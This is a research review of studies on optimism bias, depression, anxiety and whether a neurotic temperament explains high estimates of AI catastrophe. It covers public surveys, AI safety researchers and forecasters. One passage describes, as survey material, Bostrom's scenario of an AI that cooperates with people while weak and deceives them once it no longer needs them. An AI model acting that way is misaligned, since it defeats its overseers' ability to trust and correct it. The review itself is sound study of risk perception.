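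Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* points out that if this explanation is right, the same people should look pessimistic about equally rare pleasant events, because a lower figure is then bad news. Shah and colleagues ran experiments with such events and found that people did look pessimistic.

They also compared participants with an ideal reasoner, who would keep the same ratio between their own odds and the average odds after learning the true average, rather than simply move towards it. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5.) Someone who has never smoked, for example, may have good reason to put their odds of lung disease at half the average odds. If they learn that the average differs from what they thought, they should still put their own odds at half of it. The table shows how people with different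 ratios should respond when they have misjudged the average by 20 points in either direction.

| Own odds, compared with the average | Thought the average was 60%, learns it is 40% | Thought the average was 20%, learns it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 43% falls to 25% (18 points) | 11% rises to 25% (14 points) |
| The same | 60% falls to 40% (20 points) | 20% rises to 40% (20 points) |
| Double | 75% falls to 57% (18 points) | 33% rises to 57% (24 points) |

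Everyone in the table reasons perfectly, but in the updating task the people in the first row would look like optimists and those in the last row like pessimists.

The task can also classify good news as bad. Suppose someone puts their own chance of a robbery at 10% and the average at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. The news is better than they expected, but the task classifies it as bad because 30% is higher than their 10% estimate for themselves.

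### The reply, and the argument over neutral events

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, accepted that these problems can arise but denied that they explain the original results. Two earlier studies had also asked people what they thought the average was, which let researchers sort the news correctly. The bias remained. On the second problem, they pointed out that nearly all the simulated people in the critics' demonstration had odds below the average, like those in the first row of the table. Among their own participants the ratio averaged 1.12, not reliably different from 1, and in another group's data it was 1.55. Perfect reasoners with those ratios should show either no bias or the opposite bias.

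That last argument is weaker than it looks, because averaging ratios is misleading. One person with half the average odds and another with double should cancel out, but their ratios average 1.25. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that their participants' average ratio was above 1 even though the participants, on average, rated their own risk below other people's.

Garrett and Sharot's reply about pleasant events is stronger. Some of the events in the critics' experiments, such as getting a present or going to a friend's birthday party, happen to nearly everyone at some point, so people had little room to raise their estimates. The critics had also made up the average rates for the pleasant events. In other experiments, most of the events were uncommon. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who guessed at random about those events, and all 1,000 simulated experiments produced false optimism about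 bad events and false pessimism about good ones. When they used rates centered on 50%, a difference appeared in only about 5% of the simulations, as expected by chance.

For a new experiment, Garrett and Sharot surveyed 227 people about which everyday events had happened to them in the past four weeks. They used the answers as the average rates for 142 other people, who estimated how likely the events were to happen to them in the next four weeks. For bad events, participants changed their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the changes were 8.7 and 7.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second was less than a point. The experiment left out people who might be depressed, so the results describe people in fairly good spirits.

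The critics next tested events that are neither good nor bad, about which nobody has a reason to be optimistic. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) ran three versions of the task with 300 people and still found lopsided updating. Garrett and Sharot (2023) responded with *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, which tested 100 people with events such as buying laundry detergent and found no lopsided updating. They also reported that three other ways of analyzing Burton and colleagues' data showed no bias, and attributed the original result to changes to the task. Burton and colleagues had also found that results varied a lot with the method of analysis, and presented this as a flaw in the whole line of research.

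Another possibility is that people underreact to good news as well as bad. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared people with ideal reasoners and found widespread conservatism, which means changing one's mind too little.

The two sides agree that the choice of events can make people look biased when they are not, so the experiments with balanced event rates deserve the most weight. They suggest a real but modest bias about bad events. The evidence for a bias about pleasant events is much weaker.

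### How accurate the two groups were

An independent team that included Punit Shah, first author on the 2016 critique, has since repeated the work on depression. Their paper, *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022), compared 54 people with severe or fairly severe depressive symptoms with 56 who had few. For bad events, the healthy group changed their estimates by 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad, while the depressed group changed theirs by 10.5 and 11.3. For pleasant events, the healthy group showed no difference between good and bad news.

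The depressed group had further to move after good news, because its members' first estimates of bad events had often been much too high. The figures above suggest that the group was even-handed, but they don't account for this difference. As a share of the distance to the average rate, the healthy group moved 52% of the way after good news and 36% after bad, while the depressed group moved 38% and 54%. By this measure, the depressed group favored bad news about as much as the healthy group favored good news.

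Whether someone responds evenly to news is also a separate matter from whether their estimates are right. Hobbs and colleagues reported how far each group's first estimates were from the average rates, so it is possible to compare the two:

| | Bad events | Good events |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | about 31% | about 24% |
| First estimate, few depressive symptoms | 36% | 41% |
| First estimate, severe depressive symptoms | 45% | 33% |

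Healthy people overestimated their chances of misfortune by about five points and the depressed group by about 14, so the healthy group was closer to the average rate. For good events the depressed group was closer, because the healthy group expected far too many.

Unsure people's answers drift towards the middle of the scale, which may have raised both groups' estimates for everything, since most of these events were uncommon. If so, both groups were biased. The healthy group overestimated good events more and the depressed group overestimated bad events more, as we would expect if the first were optimistic and the second pessimistic. An average rate is also an imperfect standard for people in unusual circumstances. The depressed participants were less likely to have a job or own a home, and may really have faced more trouble than the average person.

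Depressed people may also find it hard to stay optimistic after good news. In the study of monthly forecasts that Dolan describes, people with many depressive symptoms readily raised their forecast of a pleasant event after it happened, but often lowered it again by the third month. Their changes to forecasts of bad events were more likely to last. Treatment can change this pattern quickly. *Evaluation of Early Ketamine Effects on Belief-Updating Biases* reports that 26 patients with treatment-resistant depression began to respond more to good news than to bad within four hours of their first dose of ketamine.

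### Threat, anxiety and the loss of optimism

Hobbs and colleagues' depressed group was also much more anxious than their healthy group, with average scores of 13 and 2 on an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of anxiety. Experiments that put people under threat come closer to isolating it.

Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, made some participants feel threatened in the laboratory and also tested firefighters on duty. People's tendency to learn more from good news than from bad disappeared when they perceived a threat. Those who showed more arousal in skin conductance, and who reported more anxiety, also became better at taking in bad news. This is the best support for the idea that anxiety can correct a bias, but it concerns temporary (state) anxiety, and people high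 in trait anxiety may already have overcorrected.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a longer-lasting threat. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (Khalid and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people tested in France during the pandemic with 58 tested before or after it. The tendency to give good news more weight than bad faded during the pandemic and had returned by June 2022. It faded because people became less responsive to good news, not significantly more responsive to bad news. People tested during the pandemic overestimated their risk of misfortune less often than the others, but by more when they did, so losing the optimistic bias did not make their estimates reliably better. The study also couldn't show whether anxiety or some other effect of the pandemic caused the change.

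Lasting anxiety may be related more to people's initial beliefs than to how they learn. *Lack of optimistic bias during social evaluation learning reflects reduced positive self-beliefs* examined how people learn what others think of them. People with more symptoms of social anxiety or depression consistently began with a less favorable view of how others saw them, but their symptoms were less consistently linked to how fast they learned. People with more depressive symptoms also thought that fictitious others were rated less favorably. These beliefs are about social approval, which is very different from the risk of robbery or disease. But if anxious people are pessimistic because of their initial beliefs, then defending their pessimism as realistic requires showing that those beliefs are accurate, as well as that they take bad news seriously.

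### When calm people are a fair standard

People in good spirits are a poor benchmark for judging how likely good events are in someone's own life, because they expected too many both in Hobbs and colleagues' experiment and in the monthly forecasts. They were much more accurate about ordinary misfortunes, which they overestimated slightly in that experiment and underestimated slightly, perhaps by chance, in the forecasts that Strunk and colleagues checked. An anxious person's estimate for such a misfortune is therefore probably too high if it is far above what calm people give, unless that person is at particular risk. In Zika and colleagues' study of laboratory shocks, however, the less anxious participants made the larger errors.

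Someone who puts their own chance of being robbed at 10% and the average at 40%, when the average is 30%, is optimistic about themselves compared with other people but too pessimistic about the world. Much of what psychologists call unrealistic optimism has this form, and it wouldn't help anyone feel safe from a danger that threatens everyone, such as extinction. An optimist could also believe that things generally work out for humanity, but that is a separate belief. The updating task can't easily test it, because extinction has no average rate to show people between their first and second estimates.

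Climate change offers a partial test because it threatens other people as well as the respondent, and scientists can supply figures. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports that people who responded more to good news than to bad news about the climate later did less to protect the environment. Optimistic learning can evidently extend beyond a person's own life. But responding more to good news doesn't show that someone underestimates the damage. Hobbs and colleagues' healthy participants also responded more to good news about misfortunes, yet they began by overestimating them.

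## Surveys of the public: technology, epidemics, the end of the world and AI

Most of the clinical studies asked people about misfortunes that might happen to them personally. Surveys of the public also ask about dangers to whole societies, such as epidemics, wars and AI, and some also measure anxiety or neuroticism. More anxious people tend to view AI more negatively. How far this supports the charge depends on what the surveys asked, because people can dislike or worry about AI without thinking it likely to cause a catastrophe.

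### Dislike, worry and probability

Disliking AI, worrying about it and expecting it to cause a catastrophe are different things. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators may hate AI and still think talk of extinction is nonsense. Someone else may think a catastrophe very unlikely and worry about it every night. An engineer may enjoy building AI systems, sleep well and put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Only the engineer has a high estimate of the risk, yet a survey of attitudes would probably classify the engineer as favorable to AI.

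Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, separately measured 159 Americans' attitudes to AI and their fear of the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Fear of the singularity correlated at only −0.30 with a favorable attitude to AI, so the two shared about 9% of their variation. On average, participants were mildly favorable to AI (4.8 on a seven-point scale, midpoint 4) and mildly afraid of the singularity (3.4 on a five-point scale, midpoint 3).

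Fear correlated more strongly, at 0.51, with agreement that the singularity would have bad consequences, such as more loneliness, though the two shared only about a quarter of their variation. This is fairly close to comparing worry with probability estimates, but participants expressed agreement with statements rather than giving percentages, and they did not say how likely the singularity was.

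### Worry about epidemics, war and the climate

Anxious people worry more about some public dangers than about others. In January 2025, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, surveyed 3,270 adults in Germany about AI and about their symptoms of anxiety. They then compared the correlation with results from earlier studies of other dangers:

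| Worry about | Correlation with anxiety symptoms | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| The coronavirus pandemic | 0.76 | 58% |
| War | 0.64 | 41% |
| AI | 0.34 | 12% |
| Climate change | 0.31 | 10% |

If a general readiness to feel anxious produced most of people's alarm about public dangers, all four correlations should be high, but those for AI and climate change are not. Some of the difference could be because the figures come from different questionnaires and different groups of people. A pandemic questionnaire that asks about feeling tense or sleeping badly partly overlaps with the general anxiety questionnaire. The pandemic itself may also cause general anxiety symptoms in people living through it.

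None of these figures concerns probability. Khalid and colleagues asked for percentages in their study of the pandemic in France, but their questions were about personal misfortunes.

### Expecting the end of the world

Some people expect a catastrophe for everyone without any reference to AI. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on such people by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. After six pilot studies, the team asked 1,409 American adults in a survey how soon the world will end, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

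Nearly one in three participants believed that the world would end in their lifetime. The team deliberately recruited people of varied religious affiliation, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole country. Religious participants thought the end was closer than nonreligious ones did. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more likely than others to expect a divine cause and to see the end as a step towards something better. People who look forward to the end of the world don't fit the picture of anxious pessimists very well, and their expectation probably owes more to their religion's teaching than to anxiety. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet also points to the wider culture, which he calls "awash in apocalyptic imagery".

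Each participant then read about one type of danger, chosen at random from five: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal (including pandemics) and technological (including unregulated AI). Participants rated how severe the danger was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. Those who thought the end of the world was near saw the dangers as more severe and were readier to support extreme measures. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk, while those who expected a divine cause gave less support to extreme measures.

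These patterns remained when Billet and his colleagues controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. If beliefs about the end of the world were only a symptom of neuroticism, the patterns should have disappeared once neuroticism was held constant.

The result therefore counts against the idea that alarm about global dangers is just temperament. But the analysis can't show whether neuroticism makes people more likely to think the end is near. If it does, temperament could still influence their view of the dangers through that belief. Participants also rated the severity of the dangers rather than their probability. Only about a fifth of them, some 280 people, read about technological dangers, so the study provides less evidence about AI than one would expect from its total sample.

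### Who dislikes AI

Sindermann, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance and Fear of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 367 people in Germany and 879 in China, most of them students. They measured the Big Five traits and used a short questionnaire about AI. The three statements on its fear scale are about being afraid of AI, AI destroying humankind and AI causing job losses. The scale therefore combines a feeling with two beliefs, and someone who is sure of the job losses but rejects the other two statements can get a middling score.

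More neurotic people scored higher on this scale in both countries, by about the same amount. The German correlation was statistically significant by the usual standard, but not after the team corrected for testing ten correlations. With 367 people, this means the correlation was between about 0.10 and 0.15, so neuroticism and fear of AI shared only 1% or 2% of their variation. The Chinese correlation remained significant after the correction, mainly because the sample was more than twice as large.

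In Germany, neuroticism still predicted fear of AI after Sindermann and colleagues controlled for age and gender. In China, where they also controlled for other personality traits, the association narrowly missed statistical significance, and only low agreeableness predicted fear. They argue that personality probably shapes people's first attitudes to AI, because it is too stable for those attitudes to have shaped it. This is reasonable for neuroticism and for people who have given AI little thought, but less convincing for anyone who has spent years thinking about the danger.

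The links were also small in Japan. *GAAIS-J*, which concerns a Japanese questionnaire on attitudes to AI, reports these correlations with the Big Five:

| Trait | Positive attitudes | Negative attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | 0.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Openness | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Neuroticism shares about 2% of its variation with negative attitudes to AI, much as it did with fear of AI in Germany. Three of the other four traits have stronger links. Low conscientiousness would be a better starting point for explaining dislike of AI by personality, but nobody has proposed it as an explanation of high AI catastrophe estimates. The commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's study suggested that openness makes people readier to believe in catastrophe. In Japan, more open people thought better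 of AI, which counts somewhat against this suggestion but doesn't refute it, because someone can be open both to AI as a tool and to strange arguments about where it leads.

Other surveys have not consistently found a link with neuroticism. *Attitudes towards AI* predicted one, partly because neurotic people in an earlier experiment had felt more eeriness after meeting a humanlike robot. But Coelho and colleagues do not mention neuroticism in their summary of the findings. They report that younger and more agreeable people were more positive about AI, and that people inclined to believe in conspiracies were more negative. Kaya and colleagues found that agreeableness predicted negative attitudes among Turkish respondents.

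How eerie people find robots is a poor guide to what they believe about the future. *Born to Fear the Machine?* used a questionnaire that separates personal unease, with statements such as "Robots scare me", from worries about society, such as that robots may make people lazier. A link between neuroticism and personal unease would be unsurprising, and we could infer almost nothing from it about how likely neurotic people think a catastrophe is.

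### Who worries about AI

The link with anxiety is clearer when a survey asks about worry, as in the German survey by Hajek and colleagues, where the correlation was 0.34. Their questionnaire has 21 statements. Eight are about being unable to learn or keep up with AI, such as being afraid to read the instructions. Six are about dependence, laziness and lost jobs, and three are about the creepiness of humanlike machines. The other four are about misuse, unspecified problems, AI getting out of control and robots becoming independent. None of the 21 mentions extinction, so a person who is frightened of using a chatbot could score higher than a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone.

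The wording probably strengthens the correlation too. In the German version, the first 18 statements all begin with the words for "I am afraid", so people who tend to describe themselves as afraid would score higher both on these statements and on a general anxiety questionnaire.

Depressive symptoms correlated with AI anxiety almost as strongly, at 0.32, and symptoms of anxiety and depression correlated with each other at 0.81. Calculating from these three correlations, anxiety symptoms and AI anxiety would correlate at about 0.15 among people with equal depressive symptoms. Depressive symptoms and AI anxiety would correlate at about 0.08 among equally anxious people. Anxiety therefore seems to matter somewhat more than depression here, unlike in the Istanbul students' expectations about their own lives, but neither adds much to the prediction of AI anxiety once the other is known.

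For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023. The abstract describes "p(doom)" as a name for both extreme negative attitudes to AI and the probability that AI will take over the world. The survey measured the attitudes by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most did not. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that more neurotic and lonelier participants tended to view AI's large-scale impact less favorably, while sociable, agreeable and technically experienced participants tended to view it more favorably.

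This result doesn't show that neurotic people have a higher p(doom), because a worrier who gives an AI takeover a 1% chance may agree with the statement and a calm person who gives it 30% may not. The team also measured neuroticism with only two items, from a ten-item questionnaire covering five personality traits, and such a short measure tends to understate any real link.

People who worry about AI are often thinking of more immediate problems than extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalization program of Zurich's universities. Participants were more concerned about immediate problems such as lost jobs and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and they stayed highly concerned about these problems even after reading dramatic warnings. The University of Zurich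 added that respondents clearly distinguished between abstract scenarios and tangible problems. When a neurotic person in one of the broader surveys reports more worry about AI, they are therefore most likely worried about something like their job.

### Whether worries about AI go together

People who worry about one problem with AI tend to worry about others. Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 for *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking, asking how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, from low-quality AI content and deepfakes to superintelligence. Every pair of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers, compared with 19% for the general factor that Booth and colleagues found in expectations of personal misfortune.

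A critic could attribute this factor to general anxiety, which would make someone worry about both deepfakes and superintelligence. The factor could equally reflect an opinion about AI, since someone who distrusts the companies that make it has reason to be concerned about fakes, job losses and loss of control. Some people also choose similar points on the scale whatever the question, which would raise every correlation. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to ask about unrelated dangers, as AI Impacts proposed, and also measure anxiety.

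The background characteristics the survey asked about, including age, education, income, politics and religion, together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned. How much people said they knew about AI made no detectable difference, though only ten of the 403 respondents claimed to be experts.

Fifty-five percent of participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Forty-three percent were more concerned about society than about themselves, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. By contrast, Butler and Mathews's anxious patients rated misfortunes as more likely to happen to themselves than to someone else. Public concern about AI therefore doesn't look much like the pessimism of anxious patients. The comparison is loose,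 because the survey asked about concern, not likelihood, and a problem that affects millions of other people may deserve more concern than its effect on one's own life.

### Loneliness and sadness

Several of these surveys suggest that a lack of company is linked to a more negative view of AI. Guingrich and Graziano's lonelier participants thought worse of it. In Hajek and colleagues' survey, divorced and widowed people scored about 77 on AI anxiety, on a scale from 21 to 147, against 69 for those living with a partner, although the two groups also differ in age. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found that less extraverted women were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. However, the evidence on extraversion conflicts. In Japan, extraversion had almost no connection with negative attitudes to AI, and earlier research had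 linked introversion with positive attitudes.

A later survey gave 351 English speakers from various countries the same three negative statements about AI that Sindermann and colleagues had used, and broke neuroticism down into fear, anger and sadness. Sadness here means a tendency to feel distress at separation from other people. People who scored higher on any of the three tended to have more negative attitudes to AI. The link was strongest for sadness, which explained 3.7% of the variation in attitudes (a correlation of about 0.19). Adding spirituality raised the figure to 5.5%, but fear did not improve the prediction enough to be kept.

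Unusually, the survey examined the three statements separately. Sadness was linked with all of them, and most strongly with the statement that AI will destroy humankind. This is among the best evidence from the general public for the critics' charge, because it connects a lasting negative disposition with a belief in extinction and not just with dislike or worry. It also suggests that the critics may have named the wrong disposition, since a tendency to sadness is closer to depression than to anxiety. But fear and sadness overlap so much that a small chance difference could have decided which had the stronger links. People can also agree that AI will destroy humankind to express disgust with AI, or because they think there is a real chance that it will. A five-point agreement scale doesn't show which they meant, or what probability they had in mind.

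### Stated probabilities

To test whether neuroticism raises estimates of AI catastrophe, researchers have to measure people's neuroticism and ask them for a probability. One survey came close. Researchers measured the Big Five personality traits, which include neuroticism, in 325 people and asked them how plausible and how probable they found scenarios of AI deception from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. In such a scenario, an AI cooperates with people while it is weak, because it is intelligent enough to see that this serves its aims, and stops when it no longer needs them.

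The researchers were mainly interested in different traits, the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, these traits were associated with how they judged Bostrom's scenarios. In the whole sample, Machiavellianism and psychopathy also predicted how people saw the risks of present-day AI, even after controlling for the Big Five, which include neuroticism.

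These results support part of the critics' reasoning, because they suggest that disposition is related to judgments about advanced AI even among people who know something about the subject. But the dispositions are not anxious ones, so the findings neither support nor weaken the charge about neuroticism. A person judging whether an advanced AI would deceive its makers may consider what they would do in its place, and manipulative people may answer differently from others, whether or not they are emotionally stable.

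Even a clear link between neuroticism and these probabilities would not have shown that more neurotic people give higher estimates of an AI catastrophe, because deception is only one step toward a catastrophe. A participant who thinks an advanced AI would probably deceive people may also think that people would catch the deception in time, or that nobody will build such a system.

Researchers can easily ask the public how likely an outcome is separately from how they feel about it. PsyPost describes a survey in which participants rated how likely various AI scenarios were, how risky they would be for the participant personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The personality measures included openness, trust in other people and confidence in one's own abilities, but not neuroticism. Adding a good measure of trait anxiety to a survey like this, and asking for likelihood as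 a percentage, would supply most of the missing data.

Until someone does this, the other surveys allow only a rough guess at the size of the effect. Hajek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between anxiety symptoms and worry about AI, and Coelho and colleagues found one of 0.51 between fear of the singularity and the expectation of bad consequences. If worry is related to probability estimates about as closely as fear was to expected consequences, and anxiety is linked to estimates only through worry, then the correlation between anxiety and estimates would be the product of the two, about 0.17. Anxiety and estimates would share 3% of their variation, and about 55 of every hundred people with above-average anxiety would have above-average estimates. The true figure could be higher if anxiety also affects estimates directly. It could be lower if the wording of the German questionnaire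 inflated the first correlation, or if people who give a percentage rely on their feelings less than people who agree or disagree with a statement.

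## AI safety researchers and forecasters: are those with high estimates more anxious?

Most members of the public have thought little about AI risk. Critics who blame high estimates on anxiety usually mean researchers and committed amateurs who have thought about it a great deal. Surveys in 2018 and 2024 measured neuroticism in this group, and one found it unusually low while the other found it unusually high. Neither team reported whether the more neurotic respondents gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe, so the critics' charge remains untested in this group.

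### Personality in the community

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. In an optional section of the movement's 2018 survey, about 1,500 people rated how well the descriptions "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" fitted them. Their average score was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most neurotic.

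Men in the movement scored lower on neuroticism than men of the same age in the general public, by 0.39 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 30 and 0.37 among those aged 31 to 40. If scores follow a bell curve, the average man in the younger group was less neurotic than about 65% of men his age. The analysts reported no such difference for women. Respondents scored about the same as American undergraduates on a separate scale of personal distress, which measures how anxious and helpless people feel in tense situations.

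The survey also asked which causes the movement should prioritize. The analysts compared each person's ratings of global poverty and mental health with their ratings of AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity's existence. Neuroticism had no significant link with a preference for prioritizing the existential threats after they adjusted for age and sex. This is some evidence against the idea that anxiety makes people take global catastrophe more seriously. However, the ratings didn't measure how likely people thought a catastrophe was, and members of the movement may be too similar for a correlation to show up.

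Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) found the opposite for neuroticism in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They work at AE Studio, a company that researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. About 125 alignment researchers answered their questionnaire, and about 250 active members of the effective altruism movement answered a parallel one. Both groups scored higher on neuroticism than the general population, and among the alignment researchers this difference was larger than for any other Big Five trait. Berg and colleagues suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what interests people in AI safety, which is close to what the critics believe.

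| | 2018 survey | AE Studio, alignment researchers | AE Studio, community members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 1,500 | about 125 | about 250 |
| Who took part | members of the movement who chose to answer an extra section | researchers with funding for alignment work | people spending at least five hours a week on a cause |
| Comparison group | people of the same age and sex | apparently a sample from Brazil | apparently a sample from Brazil |
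| Neuroticism | lower among men | higher | higher |

The comparison groups may explain much of the conflict. Brazilians may differ from the mostly English-speaking readers of the forums where AE Studio recruited. The alignment researchers were also 84% male and mostly under 30. Men tend to score lower on neuroticism than women, and young people higher than older ones, so these two imbalances would shift the average score in opposite directions. The teams also used different questionnaires. Level of commitment is a less likely explanation, because people in the 2018 survey who volunteered more than five hours a week also scored lower than AE Studio's community members.

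The 2018 comparison is more trustworthy because it was larger and matched people by age and sex. But it covers a whole movement in which AI was one cause among several, and it took place four years before ChatGPT's release brought many new people to the subject. Of the two, only AE Studio's survey singles out people who work on AI safety.

Even if alignment researchers are more neurotic than the public, anxiety and opinion may be unrelated within the field, so the most neurotic researchers may not have the highest estimates. In AE Studio's sample, a statistical model given only researchers' personality and values scores predicted their views on several alignment questions better than chance. For support for pausing or drastically slowing AI development, the best predictor was how much a researcher valued liberty. AE Studio also found a group of highly optimistic people among the leaders of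 alignment organizations, who described themselves as seeing the glass as half full. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that gloom drives the field, though an optimist by temperament can still think the danger is large.

### Distress among people who work on the problem

People who work on AI safety often say it makes them anxious. Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes, and he described the results in a 2026 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers tackling global problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Fifty-four percent reported anxiety or worry around their work, 59% some experience of burnout and 68% difficulty switching off. Forty-five percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have generalized anxiety disorder or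 major depression.

People who find their work distressing may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages are probably too high for the field as a whole. The survey also combined people who work on different causes. Someone who works on factory farming may be distressed by suffering that is already happening, and that distress has nothing to do with overestimating a probability.

An anxious temperament could cause the distress among AI safety workers, but so could the belief that the risk is high. Even a calm person may sleep badly after concluding that there is a 20% chance of everyone dying.

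Therapists' accounts suggest that the belief often comes before the anxiety. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the episode, spoke to therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risks. The therapists described people who first felt excited to have learned something important and later slid into a constant low-level state of emergency. An anxious temperament would have been present before these people encountered the ideas. However, therapists see only people who seek help, and patients may misremember how anxious they used to be. In *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field also attributes their problems to the unusual nature of the work.

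Temperament and belief can also both contribute to worry. Greenberg calls himself a lifelong worrier and says he has always tended to look for what could go wrong. He expects subjects this large to cause high rates of worry in people like him, and probably in many others.

He also described how these worries differ from the ones therapists usually treat. A therapist might ask someone who fears that a friend has stopped liking them to list the evidence for and against, which often makes the fear seem less realistic. Greenberg said this doesn't help people who worry about existential risk, because they have usually gone through the evidence already and still think the danger is real. This suggests that their estimates don't depend on a failure to consider the other side, which is the explanation MacLeod and colleagues proposed for chronic worriers. But it isn't proof, because a person can study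 a question for years and still collect mostly reasons that support one side.

According to Rodriguez (2026), some respondents said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. If their estimates stayed the same while their anxiety fell, anxiety can't have been the only thing keeping the estimates high. But nobody seems to have recorded their estimates before and after they started this work.

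Some of the distress may come from ordinary working conditions. Early-career academics whose work doesn't involve extinction have similar complaints. In an international survey by the journal Nature, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis of studies of doctoral students found clinically significant anxiety in 17% and depression in 24%. Many people in AI safety have similarly insecure jobs. One estimate put the staff of AI safety organizations at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, while people who run training programs expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Most fellows therefore have to compete for another temporary post, or for one of the few permanent jobs, within months of starting.

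Stressful work can also drive anxious people away. Bomb disposal would frighten almost anyone, but the people who stay in it are probably calmer than average. If the most anxious people leave AI safety, or never join, those who remain could score low on neuroticism even though the work distresses them, which might be one reason for the low scores in the 2018 survey. Expecting a catastrophe could also raise neuroticism scores, because someone who has expected one for five years may honestly agree that they are "anxious, easily upset". Personality scores change slowly, but AE Studio's higher figures could partly reflect what its respondents believed about AI. To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure people's neuroticism before they encounter the arguments, then track their estimates and anxiety for several years.

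### The concerned and the sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to find out why well-informed people disagree about AI risk. It brought together 22 sceptical and concerned participants to collaborate. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

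Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They estimated how likely a catastrophe would be given each possible answer. If a sceptic's estimate would rise sharply after some event in 2028, and a concerned participant's would fall sharply without it, either outcome would bring their estimates closer together. The method can show whether two people are waiting for the same evidence, even if neither changes their mind during the study.

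Neither group moved much towards the other. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that the main disagreements were about the long-term future of AI and which side had the burden of proof. Lack of information or of exposure to opposing views did not explain the gap. Two people who disagree about the burden of proof can read the same evidence and barely change their estimates. One who thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence will start near zero and wait for a reason to go higher, while one who thinks that creating a more capable species is dangerous unless there is proof of safety will start much higher.

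The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major decline in population or very low well-being. This fits poorly with the idea that neuroticism makes the whole world seem dangerous, because a general sense of danger should have pushed the groups' estimates far apart on this question too. They seem to have disagreed more about how soon AI could do such harm than about whether it ever could.

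Temperament could explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates for 2100, but the gap is probably too large for it to explain most. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each group gives every step the same probability, the concerned group's 20% implies 72% per step and the sceptics' 0.12% implies 26%. That difference is wider than the one between fearful and calm fliers' estimates of air disasters (43% and 13%). To explain it, temperament would have to shift estimates at every step by more than a phobia shifts estimates of the very thing a person fears. With ten steps the figures would be 85% and 51%, which is still a wide gap.

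Nobody seems to have published personality scores for the participants. The study's public code and data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, include a file of crux forecasts that identifies people by alias and camp. Scores would not have settled much anyway. With 22 people, a correlation must reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, twice the size of the average link between fear and the response to risk in Wake and colleagues' meta-analysis. The two camps also came largely from different professions, so any difference in neuroticism might only have reflected who becomes a superforecaster and who becomes an AI expert.

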